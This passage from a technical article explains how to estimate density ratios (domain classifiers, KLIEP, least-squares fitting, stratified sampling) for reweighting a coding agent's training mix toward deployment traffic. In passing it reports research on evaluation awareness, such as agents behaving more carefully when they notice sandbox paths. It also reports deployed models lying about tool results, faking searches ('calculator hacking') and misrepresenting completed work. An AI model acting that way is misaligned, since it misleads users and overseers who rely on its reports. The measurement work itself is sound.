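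Whether that is worth it depends on how the agent behaves. Suppose that it fails on 1% of routine edits with a specification and 3% of those without. The coarse weights still predict a deployment failure rate of 2.8%, but the true rate is now 3.5%. In general, the amount by which the coarse estimate falls short is

E_train[ Cov(r(x), f(x) | z) ]

where f(x) is the agent's failure rate in context x, and the covariance measures how far r and f rise and fall together among contexts with the same z. It is 1.2 percentage points for routine edits and zero for the other tasks, and routine edits make up 60% of training, which gives the missing 0.7 points.

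This formula implies that leaving out a feature does no harm if, among contexts that are otherwise alike, the feature has no effect on what happens or is equally common in training and deployment. The worst features to keep are those that identify the source of a context but have no effect on the agent, because they reduce the effective sample size without correcting anything.

### Features to strip and features to keep

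For a coding agent, some features are easy to sort by this rule:

| Feature | Decision | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timestamps | Strip | Give training contexts dates from deployment, and the reverse. η should stay the same. |
| Sandbox paths | Strip the string, keep the folder's role | Swap path prefixes between the two sides. η should stay the same. |
| Template phrases | Strip | Rewrite user requests in the training template and training requests in users' style. η should stay the same. |
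| Tool permissions | Keep | Run the agent on pairs of contexts that differ only in whether it can write files or send messages. If its failure rate changes, z must record the permission. |
| Reversibility | Keep | Have people mark which contexts have a backup. A simple model should be able to predict their marks from z. |
| Whose data the task touches | Keep | Change the owner of the files from the user to a customer. z should change. |

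For the swaps in the first three rows, the developer should also run the agent on both versions of the context to check that it behaves the same way. If the agent is more careful when it notices a sandbox path, the developer has to change the path in the environment itself. If the path were only hidden from the classifier, identical features would lead to different outcomes in training and deployment.

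*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows why the template test matters. Researchers had used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that work on a language model's internal activations, to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts. Devbunova trained one on benchmark questions and real user requests of matching length, then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations. Restyling the requests in an academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the layout.

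She then trained a second probe on all four combinations of source and format, and its error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. A developer can do the same by adding reformatted copies of both training and deployment contexts to the classifier's training data. The result probably makes the method look better than it is, because the informal "evaluation" prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which the probe may have learned to recognise.

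Rewriting can also leave traces. Devbunova's rewriting model sometimes added answers to the questions, and before she removed them, the original probe flagged only 55 to 70% of the rewritten requests. If a developer uses a language model to standardise contexts, it should rewrite both the training and the deployment contexts, because otherwise its style would show which ones it had rewritten.

The features worth keeping are harder to extract, because prompts rarely say things like "this folder has no backup". A language model can label them, as Anthropic had Claude label irreversible actions in its traffic, but the labels have to come from the context alone. They can record that the task allows deletion and there is no backup, but not that the agent deleted the folder, because that depends on the policy and would bring the policy ratio back into the estimate.

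### When the context is not enough

A classifier that receives only the context can't detect differences that appear later, such as those between real and simulated users.

One way to detect them is to train a separate classifier for each step t, using the prefix of the episode up to that step. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to separate successful agent runs from failed ones, rather than training from deployment. A second model, the verifier, scores the run after every step. For each t, a logistic regression takes the scores so far and estimates the probability that the run will succeed. This probability is then converted as for a domain classifier, with "failed" in place of "deployment", to give the density ratio of these scores in failed runs to successful ones.

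The system stops a run when this ratio crosses a threshold. To set the threshold, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio that each successful run in a calibration set reaches, then choose a value that only a permitted share of successful runs should exceed. With that share set at 40%, the method caught 78% of failed runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and wrongly stopped 31% of successful ones. Using the verifier's raw score caught 84% of failed runs but wrongly stopped 60% of successful ones. Applying the same threshold procedure to the raw score caught only 36% of failed runs.

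If trained on domain labels instead of success labels, the same design would estimate how typical an unfinished episode is of deployment. A few hundred calibration runs were enough for Sadhuka and colleagues, but their classifiers received only a short list of scores. Training on raw transcripts would take far more runs. The density ratio for an unfinished episode also includes the policy ratio for the steps so far, so it makes sense only if the same model produced both the training and deployment episodes.

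A pair of classifiers can remove the policy ratio. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this for simulated robots that practise in one environment and work in another with different physics. One of their classifiers receives the current state, the action and the next state, and the other receives only the state and the action. In the notation used here, their odds are

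with the response: (n_deploy / n_train) · [p_deploy(h, a) / p_train(h, a)] · [P_deploy(o | h, a) / P_train(o | h, a)]

without the response: (n_deploy / n_train) · [p_deploy(h, a) / p_train(h, a)]

Dividing the upper line by the lower one leaves only the environment ratio for that step, because the contexts, policies and sample sizes cancel. Suppose an agent asks whether to delete some files and the user changes the subject. If the classifier gives odds of 9 when its input includes the reply, and the other classifier gives odds of 3 without it, this reply to this question is three times as common in deployment as in training.

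Eysenbach and colleagues added the logarithm of this ratio to the robot's reward, which penalises moves that work only in the practice environment. In three of their four tasks, the robot had a broken joint in the target environment but not in practice. In the fourth, an obstacle appeared only in the target environment. The method matched or beat training directly in the target environment on three of the four tasks, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience there. Removing the classifier that doesn't see the next state made results considerably worse, because the remaining classifier could identify practice data from states that the robot visited more often in practice. Using the ratio as an importance weight also performed poorly.

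Later results for the method were less favorable. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that varies friction, gravity, joints, body shape and maze layout, and found that no method was best across all of these changes. Weighting by the classifier's ratio often did worse than changing the reward, although both did comparatively well on robot-hand tasks where most methods failed. Mixing the data from both environments without any correction did well on many tasks.

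Some newer methods drop the classifiers. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one, DmC, which weights each step based on its distance to similar steps in the two datasets. The weight ranks steps by closeness to the target environment but does not estimate the density ratio. *Efficient Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics- and Value-Aligned Data Filtering* (2025) argues that selecting data only by how well the physics match can discard examples of good behavior.

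All of these experiments use simulated robots. The hardest of Eysenbach and colleagues' tasks described the robot with 111 numbers, whereas a language agent's history can run to many thousands of tokens. The environment ratio is also the quotient of two estimates, both of which may be noisy. For language agents, the pair of classifiers is probably more useful for finding faults in a simulated user than for weighting. A developer can sort real users' replies by their estimated ratio, read the ones the simulation almost never produces, and change the simulated user to match.

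## Which deployment records can stand for future traffic?

A domain classifier compares the training mix with whatever deployment records the developer gives it. Those records come from the past and usually cover only part of the traffic, but the weights have to suit an agent that will meet its users next month. If p_log is the density of contexts in the chosen records and p_future their density in the traffic to come, then

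p_future(x) / p_train(x) = [p_log(x) / p_train(x)] · [p_future(x) / p_log(x)]

The classifier estimates p_log(x) / p_train(x). Its data contains no information about p_future(x) / p_log(x), so the developer has to choose records for which that ratio stays close to 1.

### Forecasting a new model's behavior from old conversations

In a large OpenAI study from June 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested how far old records can stand in for new traffic. They drew user messages at random from conversations with a model already in use. They deleted everything after each chosen message and had a candidate for release write the next reply to what remained (the prefix). A grading model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as harassment or lying about tool results. They used the share of bad replies to forecast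 how often the candidate would misbehave once deployed.

The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, conversations with file attachments, API requests, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It compares one deployment with the next and includes no training environments, so it bears on p_future / p_log and not on the ratio to the training mix.

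The forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5× between models. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 right. The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results. Over all 20 categories, these forecasts did no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

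Williams and colleagues split the error into two parts by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. With its own prefixes, any difference between the simulated and production rates must come from the simulated environment, for example unrealistic tool responses. The difference between the two simulated rates comes from using old prefixes. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. Better logs can reduce only the error from old prefixes, because environment error breaks the covariate shift assumption.

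The 2.5× figure is fairly reassuring about average rates in chat, but less so about individual weights. If network requests in the coding example doubled from 9.9% to 19.8% of deployment, replacing routine edits, the overall failure rate would rise only from 2.8% to 3.6%, but the correct weight for network requests would double. Old prefixes also contain the old model's replies, so the prefix error combines changes in what users ask with the effects of those replies.

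### How far back to go

A long window supplies more records and evens out seasonal swings, but a short one is closer to current use. Williams and colleagues chose long windows and later concluded that recent data might have been better. They had tracked weekly misbehavior rates during each model's deployment. The median variation across categories was larger within one model's deployment than between consecutive models, but the largest variations were greater between models. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these deployments, so not all of the variation came from changes in what users asked.

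The system prompt is part of the context and the developer knows what the next one will contain, so the developer can put the planned system prompt and tool list into the old records before fitting. This keeps the classifier from learning obsolete differences. For changes in users' requests, the developer can instead test on past traffic by computing weights from January's logs and checking whether the weighted training mix has the same share of network requests as March's traffic. Repeating this with log windows of several lengths shows which length would have worked best.

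Very old records can still predict average behavior. WildChat is a public dataset of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, collected from users who agreed to publication in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Williams and colleagues had each of three newer models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts missed the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI logs. Individual forecasts could miss by much more. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate.

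Estimating a density ratio requires records whose mix of contexts resembles that of future traffic, and WildChat looks poor for this purpose. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user turns, and 3% contained only a greeting. Training the classifier on these conversations as the deployment sample would raise the weights of short, trivial training contexts.

### Why chat results may not carry over to agents

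Each forecast covered a single reply, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions after one request. The context is also harder to recover, because a chat log holds nearly all of it, but a coding agent's log may hold the request without the repository it refers to. For agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees and could sample only from those with a complete record of the code. If such sessions differ from the rest, a ratio based on them will be inaccurate. Employees are also unusual users, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that findings from internal use may not generalize to other settings.

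Sheahan and Carroll give a rough indication of how much worse public chats do on agent-like behavior. WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with agentic use, such as misrepresenting completed work, as for the other kinds. That multiple is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× over eight categories that include these six, so the two figures probably use different kinds of average. It is plausible that public chats do worse on agentic misbehavior, but even the production data in this comparison came from ChatGPT and contained few agentic sessions.

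A more capable agent also changes the traffic it receives. Once it can finish a day-long migration, users start asking for migrations, which hardly appear in the old logs because the previous agent failed at them. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show robustness to such jumps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model trained for long tasks produced failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed. The report compares evaluations with actual use, but old logs could easily miss such failures too.

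The developer can at least bound the effect of new uses. If they make up a share ε of future traffic, every ratio for the old uses is multiplied by 1 − ε. With ε at 10%, the coding agent's predicted failure rate of 2.8% becomes a range from 2.5%, if it never fails on the new tasks, to 12.5%, if it always does. After release, the developer can replace the guessed ε with an estimate from the first weeks of logs.

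### Turns, sessions or users

Williams and colleagues sampled user turns, which suits forecasting individual replies but makes a conversation with 50 user messages 50 times as likely to contribute as a conversation with one. Sessions are a better unit for weighting training episodes, provided that each session is one episode, because each session then starts from one context, as each training episode does.

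Sampling by user gives a different answer from sampling by session. Suppose 99 users start two sessions a day each, and one user's script starts 198. The script accounts for half of the sessions but only 1% of the users. Sessions are the right unit if the developer wants a failure rate per session, but half of the estimate then depends on one customer, who might leave, so it's worth computing the weights with and without the heaviest users.

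Records from the same user also resemble one another and so carry less information than their number suggests. If each user supplies m records, and ρ is the correlation between two records from one user, n records are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

independent ones. With 2,000 users, 20 records each and ρ = 0.3, the 40,000 deployment records in the coding example are worth about 5,970. Williams and colleagues' error bars treat every sampled turn as independent, which probably matters little for a service as large as ChatGPT. For an agent with a few thousand customers it matters a lot. A developer can measure the uncertainty by drawing whole users at random with replacement, refitting the classifier, and repeating this to see how much the weights move.

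### What filters remove and test runs add

Let s(x) be the probability that a deployment context x ends up in the classifier's sample, and s̄ the average of s over all deployment traffic. The classifier then estimates

r(x) · s(x) / s̄

instead of r(x). Suppose that half of all contexts pass the consent and privacy filters, but only 10% of those that involve customers' data. The estimated ratio for customer data comes out five times too low. If the developer can count how many sessions of each kind the filters drop, without keeping their text, dividing by s(x) / s̄ corrects the ratio. Where s(x) is zero, as for Enterprise traffic in the OpenAI study, there is nothing to correct. Privacy software can also leave placeholders where names used to be, so the developer should run it on the training contexts too.

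Test runs cause the opposite problem. In the coding example, potentially destructive commands make up 0.1% of deployment. If 1% of the log comes from a safety test suite full of such commands, their share rises to 1.1% and their density ratio rises elevenfold, from 0.005 to 0.055. The same test runs would barely change the ratio for routine edits.

The developer should identify test runs by the account that ran them, because a filter that removes text resembling a test would also delete some real traffic. Williams and colleagues found that most of the real ChatGPT conversations that a detector misclassified as evaluations involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

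### Sampling rare hazards at a higher rate

Even a clean random sample of 40,000 records contains only about 40 potentially destructive commands. Williams and colleagues note that their own method has the same limitation, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a million. They suggest oversampling risky cases and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, but did not try this.

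*Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) describes how YouTube uses importance sampling to estimate the share of videos that break its rules, because uniform sampling, though unbiased, is less precise when violations are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a daily measurement in which a machine-learning model guides the sampling and a language model labels the sampled content.

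For agent logs, a screen that takes little compute first flags suspected hazards. The developer samples flagged records at a high known rate and the rest at a low one, then weights each sampled record by the inverse of its sampling rate. Suppose 1,000 of a log's million contexts contain potentially destructive commands, and the screen flags 10,000 contexts, including 900 of those 1,000.

| Group | Contexts in log | Sampling rate | Records drawn | Destructive commands drawn | Divided by rate |
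| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 | 450 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 2% | 19,800 | 2 | 100 |

The sample contains 452 destructive commands, compared with about 25 in a uniform sample of the same size, and the corrected total is still 1,000. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two unflagged commands, because each represents 50 records. Sampling nothing from the unflagged group would be worse, because the estimate would omit the 100 destructive commands that the screen missed.

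To use this sample in the domain classifier, the developer multiplies the log loss of each flagged record by 2 and of each unflagged record by 50. In the sample-size factor, n_deploy becomes the sum of these multipliers over all sampled records, which is 1,000,000. With 10,000 training episodes, the factor is 0.01. The odds for destructive commands are 1,000 to 2,000, or 0.5, so the correct weight is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Without the multipliers, the weight would be about 0.091, or 18 times too large.

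The screen may use the whole episode, even though the classifier should use only the context, because dividing by a known selection rate corrects for the selection, whatever it was based on. OpenAI found one such signal in ChatGPT conversations, which were roughly twice as likely to contain a problem when the user's mood worsened. That signal helps only a little compared with the screen in the example, which makes hazards 90 times as common among flagged records as in the whole log.

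OpenAI has also introduced LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively), which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for safety evaluation. It could plausibly serve as the screen, but OpenAI's summary gives no accuracy figures or sampling rates. The sampling rates matter most here because a search that finds hazardous records without a known chance of picking each one can suggest new training tasks but can't show how common those hazards are.

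## How do KLIEP and least-squares fitting work, and when do they beat a classifier?

A domain classifier estimates a probability, which the developer then converts into a ratio. KLIEP and least-squares fitting estimate the ratio directly from the same two samples of contexts. In their inventors' tests on small numerical datasets, both gave better weights than logistic regression on average, but nearly all of the difference came from four variants of one dataset. In a later test on product reviews, logistic regression did better than KLIEP and about as well as least squares.

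### A ratio built from kernels

Both methods usually model the ratio as a weighted sum of simple functions:

r̂(x) = α₁ · φ₁(x) + α₂ · φ₂(x) + … + α_b · φ_b(x), with every α at least 0

φ_l(x) = exp(−‖x − c_l‖² / 2σ²)

The input x must be a list of numbers, such as an embedding. Each φ is a Gaussian kernel, a bump that has height 1 at its centre c and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by the width σ. The centres and the width are fixed in advance, so fitting means finding the coefficients α.

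Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced KLIEP in 2007 in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*. They centred the bumps on 100 points drawn at random from the deployment sample. A sum of bumps needs many bumps where the function is large but few where it is close to zero, and the ratio is large where deployment is dense and training is sparse. Adding centres at the training points didn't improve their results.

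Randomly chosen centres are likely to miss rare hazards. If potentially destructive commands make up 0.1% of deployment, there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 centres is such a command. The estimated ratio for these commands then comes only from the tails of bumps centred elsewhere, and may be close to zero even if the true ratio is 10. A developer can avoid this by adding some centres by hand, because neither method requires random centres.

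### KLIEP

If r̂ is correct, r̂(x) · p_train(x) equals the deployment density. KLIEP looks for the coefficients that bring this product as close as possible to p_deploy. It measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average log of one density divided by the other:

E_deploy[ log( p_deploy / (r̂ · p_train) ) ] = E_deploy[log r] − E_deploy[log r̂]

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the coefficients, so the best r̂ is the one with the highest average log on deployment data. Doubling every coefficient would always raise that average, however, so the problem needs a constraint. Since a density ratio must average to 1 over the training mix, the full problem is:

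maximise (1/n_deploy) · Σ log r̂(x) over the deployment contexts

subject to (1/n_train) · Σ r̂(x) = 1 over the training contexts, and every α ≥ 0

Deployment data appears only in the objective and training data only in the constraint. The problem is convex, so a simple uphill search can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The published algorithm repeats four steps until the coefficients settle:

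1. Move the coefficients a small distance in the direction that raises the average log ratio fastest.
2. Shift them so that the training average returns to 1.
3. Set any negative coefficient to 0.
4. Rescale all of them so that the training average is exactly 1.

Many coefficients usually end at zero, which makes the fitted ratio quick to compute for new contexts.

The estimated ratio depends heavily on the kernel width σ. In the longer journal version, Sugiyama and colleagues illustrated this with one-dimensional data, where narrow kernels gave a ratio that jumped up and down and wide ones smoothed away its shape. KLIEP chooses the width by cross-validation on deployment data. The developer splits the deployment contexts into five parts, fits the ratio on four of them together with all the training contexts, and computes the average log ratio on the fifth. The developer repeats this with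 each part held out, then picks the width with the highest average score. A kernel that is too narrow scores badly because some held-out contexts lie far from every centre, where r̂ is nearly zero and its log is a large negative number.

Splitting only the deployment data suited the problems Sugiyama and colleagues had in mind, which had few training points and many test points. For hazards, agent developers may instead have many training examples and few deployment examples. In the coding example, the 40,000 deployment records contain 40 destructive commands, so each of the five parts would hold about eight.

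The journal version also proves convergence rates for KLIEP. With a fixed set of kernels and n samples each from training and deployment, the error relative to the best ratio the model can express shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Convergence is slightly slower when the kernels are centred on the sample points. The proofs assume that the true ratio lies between two positive bounds wherever the data can fall, which excludes situations that occur in deployment but never in training.

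### Least-squares fitting

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF) asks for the ratio with the smallest squared error over the training mix. At first this looks impossible, because the error involves the unknown r:

½ · E_train[(r̂ − r)²] = ½ · E_train[r̂²] − E_train[r · r̂] + ½ · E_train[r²]

The last term is unknown but doesn't depend on r̂, so it can't affect which r̂ is best. The middle term also contains r, but the reweighting identity turns E_train[r · r̂] into E_deploy[r̂], a plain average over deployment contexts. What remains is

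½ · E_train[r̂²] − E_deploy[r̂]

and a developer can estimate both averages from data. With the kernel model, this becomes

½ · αᵀHα − hᵀα

where H is a b × b table and h is a list of b numbers. The entry of H for kernels l and m is the average of φ_l(x) · φ_m(x) over the training contexts. The l-th entry of h is the average of φ_l(x) over the deployment contexts.

Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, in *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection*, first solve this with the requirement that no coefficient is negative, which takes an iterative solver. Their faster version, uLSIF (the u stands for "unconstrained"), drops the requirement and adds a penalty of ½ · λ · Σα². Setting the derivative to zero then gives the answer in one line:

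α = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

where I is the identity matrix. uLSIF then replaces any negative coefficient with 0. Kanamori and colleagues argue that this rarely does much damage, because the penalty already holds the coefficients near zero.

The closed form also makes tuning much faster. Leave-one-out cross-validation normally requires a new fit for every omitted data point. uLSIF omits one training context and one deployment context at a time, and its score is the average of

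½ · r̂(omitted training context)² − r̂(omitted deployment context)

with r̂ fitted on everything else. Removing a pair of points changes H and h only slightly, and a standard formula for updating a matrix inverse gives every one of these fits from a single inversion. Computing all the scores for one choice of σ and λ therefore takes about as long as one ordinary fit.

On agent data, this shortcut makes very narrow kernels look better than they are, because omitting one context leaves its near-copies from the same user or environment in the fitting data. Omitting whole users and environments at a time is safer, as with a classifier. That requires separate fits, but with 100 kernels each fit only involves solving 100 linear equations.

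### Two kernels by hand

Suppose x is 0 for a precisely specified request and 1 for a vague one. Half of the training contexts are vague, compared with 80% in deployment. The true ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for precise requests and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for vague ones.

Put one kernel at 0 and the other at 1, with σ = 0.557, so that each kernel has height 1 at its own centre and 0.2 at the other. A precise request gives the kernel values (1, 0.2) and a vague one (0.2, 1). Averaging over the two halves of the training mix gives

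H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.52

H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2

and averaging over deployment gives

h₁ = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36

h₂ = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.84

Without a penalty, the two equations 0.52α₁ + 0.2α₂ = 0.36 and 0.2α₁ + 0.52α₂ = 0.84 give α₁ = 0.083 and α₂ = 1.583. The estimated ratio is 0.083 + 0.2 × 1.583 = 0.4 for precise requests and 0.2 × 0.083 + 1.583 = 1.6 for vague ones, which are both correct. KLIEP finds the same values.

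A penalty of λ = 0.1 changes 0.52 to 0.62 in both equations. The coefficients become 0.160 and 1.303, and the ratios become 0.42 and 1.34. The ratios average 0.88 over the training data because the penalty shrinks the coefficients overall and uLSIF, unlike KLIEP, has no constraint keeping the average at 1. Dividing both ratios by this average gives 0.48 and 1.52.

With wider kernels (σ = 0.849), each kernel has height 0.5 at the other's centre. Without a penalty, the solution is α₁ = −0.533 and α₂ = 1.867, which would reproduce the true ratios. But uLSIF sets the negative coefficient to 0, so the ratios become 0.93 and 1.87, which average 1.4. Dividing by that average gives 0.67 and 1.33. KLIEP gives the same ratios, because no non-negative mixture of kernels this wide can make the ratio for vague requests more than twice that for precise ones.

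Cross-validation would detect this. If 80% of the held-out deployment contexts are also vague requests, KLIEP's score is 0.193 with the narrow kernels (0.2 × log 0.4 + 0.8 × log 1.6) and 0.149 with the wide ones.

### Kernel mean matching

Kernel mean matching is an older method related to both KLIEP and least-squares fitting. It gives each training context a weight, chosen so that the weighted training average of the kernel features matches their deployment average as closely as possible. The basic version returns only these weights, not a function that a developer could score on held-out contexts, so choosing the kernel width is hard. A common rule sets the width to the median distance between points, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, in *Density Ratio Estimation*, see no strong justification for it. They also note that even with a version that returns a function, a developer can't use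 the matching score to choose the width, because a good match doesn't mean the kernel is good.

### The original tests

Both conference papers begin with a simulation in which the true ratio is known. Training points come from a Gaussian centred at the origin, and 1,000 deployment points come from the same distribution shifted by 1 along the first axis. One series raises the number of dimensions from 1 to 20 with 100 training points, and the other raises the number of training points from 50 to 150 in 10 dimensions. Each setting has 100 runs. The measure is the mean squared error of the weights after rescaling them to sum to 1.

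As the number of dimensions grew, dividing two separately estimated densities lost much more accuracy than the direct methods did. In the 2007 paper, KLIEP was significantly more accurate than logistic regression. In the 2008 paper, Kanamori and colleagues found uLSIF about as accurate as logistic regression, which they counted as the best existing method in this simulation. One likely reason for the change is that the 2007 study tuned only the kernel width of the logistic regression, while the 2008 study also tuned its penalty.

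The simulation was also harder for logistic regression than it needed to be, because both papers used Gaussian kernels as its inputs instead of the raw coordinates. For these two Gaussians, the log of the true ratio is x₁ − ½, where x₁ is the first coordinate. A logistic regression on the raw coordinates has this form and would need at most 21 parameters.

A second test measured how the weights affect a model's predictions. It used nine public datasets with 7 to 21 inputs, five for regression and four for classification. In each run, points with a high value of one randomly chosen input were more likely to be in the test sample. Sugiyama and colleagues then trained a model with 50 kernels on 100 weighted training points and used it to predict 500 test points. They kept the model small so that weighting could make a difference.

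The table gives the test errors from Kanamori and colleagues' version, divided by the error without weights, so a value below 1 means weighting helped. The middle columns give separate averages for four variants of one regression dataset, "kin", and for the other five datasets. Times are relative to uLSIF.

| Method | All nine | Four kin variants | Other five | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
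| KLIEP | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 3.64 |
| uLSIF | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.95 | 3.27 |
| Two separate densities | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Kernel mean matching | 1.17 | 1.45 | 0.96 | 3.50 |

On the kin data, weights from logistic regression made predictions considerably worse than using no weights. On the other five datasets, logistic regression did exactly as well as KLIEP. The overall averages are therefore weak evidence about which method would do best on a new kind of data. KLIEP and uLSIF do seem less likely to perform very badly, since the worst result on any dataset was 0.99 for KLIEP, 1.04 for uLSIF and 1.38 for logistic regression.

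The largest advantage of uLSIF is speed. In a simulation by Kanamori and colleagues, it was 5 to 10 times faster than logistic regression, counting the search over 81 combinations of width and penalty. But logistic regression took no more than about 15 seconds, so speed is hardly a reason to choose uLSIF for samples of this size.

The 2008 paper also used the ratio to find outliers. Each of 12 datasets had a clean reference sample and a second sample that included a few points of another kind, which should get a low ratio. The average AUROC was 0.685 for KLIEP, 0.661 for uLSIF and 0.530 for logistic regression. On five datasets, logistic regression scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. KLIEP took nearly 12 times as long as uLSIF.

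### One family of losses

The three methods have a common form. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, show that existing ratio estimators are special cases of one framework. A Bregman divergence starts from a function f that curves upward everywhere, and measures the gap at r between the function and its tangent at r̂:

B(r, r̂) = f(r) − f(r̂) − f′(r̂) · (r − r̂)

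The gap is zero only when r̂ = r. Averaging it over the training mix and applying the reweighting identity leaves, apart from a constant,

E_train[ f′(r̂) · r̂ − f(r̂) ] − E_deploy[ f′(r̂) ]

The same step that made least-squares fitting possible therefore works for any such f, and each choice gives a different method:

| Method | f(t) | Charge per training context | Charge per deployment context | Curvature f″(t) |
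| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | t²/2 | r̂²/2 | −r̂ | 1 |
| KLIEP | t · log t − t | r̂ | −log r̂ | 1/t |
| Logistic regression | t · log t − (1+t) · log(1+t) | log(1+r̂) | log(1+r̂) − log r̂ | 1/(t(1+t)) |

The KLIEP row replaces the constraint with a penalty of r̂ on each training context. Choosing the scale of r̂ that minimizes the loss then makes its training average exactly 1. In the last row, substituting η = r̂/(1+r̂) turns the two penalties into −log(1−η) and −log η, which is log loss for samples of equal size.

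Menon and Ong (2016) reached the same connection from the classification side in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*. They showed that KLIEP and LSIF are both losses for a classifier whose probability is r̂/(1+r̂). Their theorem, which Zellinger later used, relates a classifier's loss to the error in its ratio, measured by a Bregman divergence. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, all of these losses would lead to the same ratio. They lead to different ratios when the model can't fit every region at once, so that reducing errors in one region increases them in another.

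The curvature of f determines this trade-off, because a small error e at a true ratio of t adds about ½ · f″(t) · e² to the loss. Least squares penalizes an error of 0.05 equally at every ratio. KLIEP penalizes it 100 times as much at a ratio of 0.1 as at a ratio of 10, compared with 1,000 times as much for log loss.

To test this, Menon and Ong built three losses that put most of their weight on ratios near 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. They fitted the same linear model with each loss, using 50,000 points from each of two distributions. Each fitted model was most accurate near the ratio its loss emphasised.

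For proportional errors, however, all three methods penalize errors more at large ratios. A 20% error at a ratio of 10 adds 10 times as much to the loss as a 20% error at 0.1 under logistic regression, 100 times as much under KLIEP and 10,000 times as much under least squares. Logistic regression therefore still takes large ratios into account, but under least squares a few contexts with very large ratios can dominate the fit.

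There is still a good reason to care about squared error. If f(x) is now the agent's failure rate in context x, the error in the estimated deployment failure rate is E_train[(r̂ − r) · f]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, its size is at most

√( E_train[(r̂ − r)²] · E_train[f²] )

and least squares minimises the first factor. Menon and Ong make a similar case for training, citing an earlier proof that a small squared error in the weights limits the damage to a kernel-based learner. Both bounds describe the worst case, though, and the noise from a few very large ratios can easily outweigh the benefit in a small sample.

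### When the model is right, and when it is wrong

Kanamori, Suzuki and Sugiyama (2010), in *Theoretical Analysis of Density Ratio Estimation*, compared three approaches mathematically: fitting the two densities separately and dividing, logistic regression, and fitting the ratio directly by Kullback-Leibler divergence, as KLIEP does. If both densities are known to belong to the exponential family, which includes the Gaussian and many other common distributions, dividing the fitted densities is best, logistic regression is second and direct fitting is last. When that assumption fails, direct fitting is better than both. Since an exact model is almost never available in practice, they call direct fitting the most promising.

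The first half of this result holds only when the developer knows the right family, so it doesn't contradict the earlier case against dividing two densities. A developer who knows that contexts are Gaussian can use every data point to estimate a few means and correlations, and fitting only the ratio loses that information, but nobody knows such a family for coding requests. Sugiyama and colleagues also cite a related theorem by Qin, which shows that logistic regression has the smallest variance in large samples among a broad class of estimators, provided that its model is correct and includes a constant term.

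The second half favours KLIEP for agent data, but by less than it appears to. The ranking doesn't cover least squares. It also can't be used to choose between a kernel model of the ratio and a classifier on a good embedding, because these use different models, and better features could easily matter more than a better loss.

### From numbers to text

The simulations and the nine prediction datasets had at most 21 inputs, and the kernel model works poorly with many more. A Gaussian kernel is informative only if some pairs of points are much closer than others. For two random points from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the squared distance has a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). In 10,000 dimensions, the mean is 20,000 and the standard deviation is only 1.4% of that. With a kernel width of σ = 100, the kernel value for nearly every pair is about 0.37, so the estimated ratio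 is almost constant. With a much smaller σ, the value is practically zero for any two different points, so the kernel finds no similarity between one deployment context and another.

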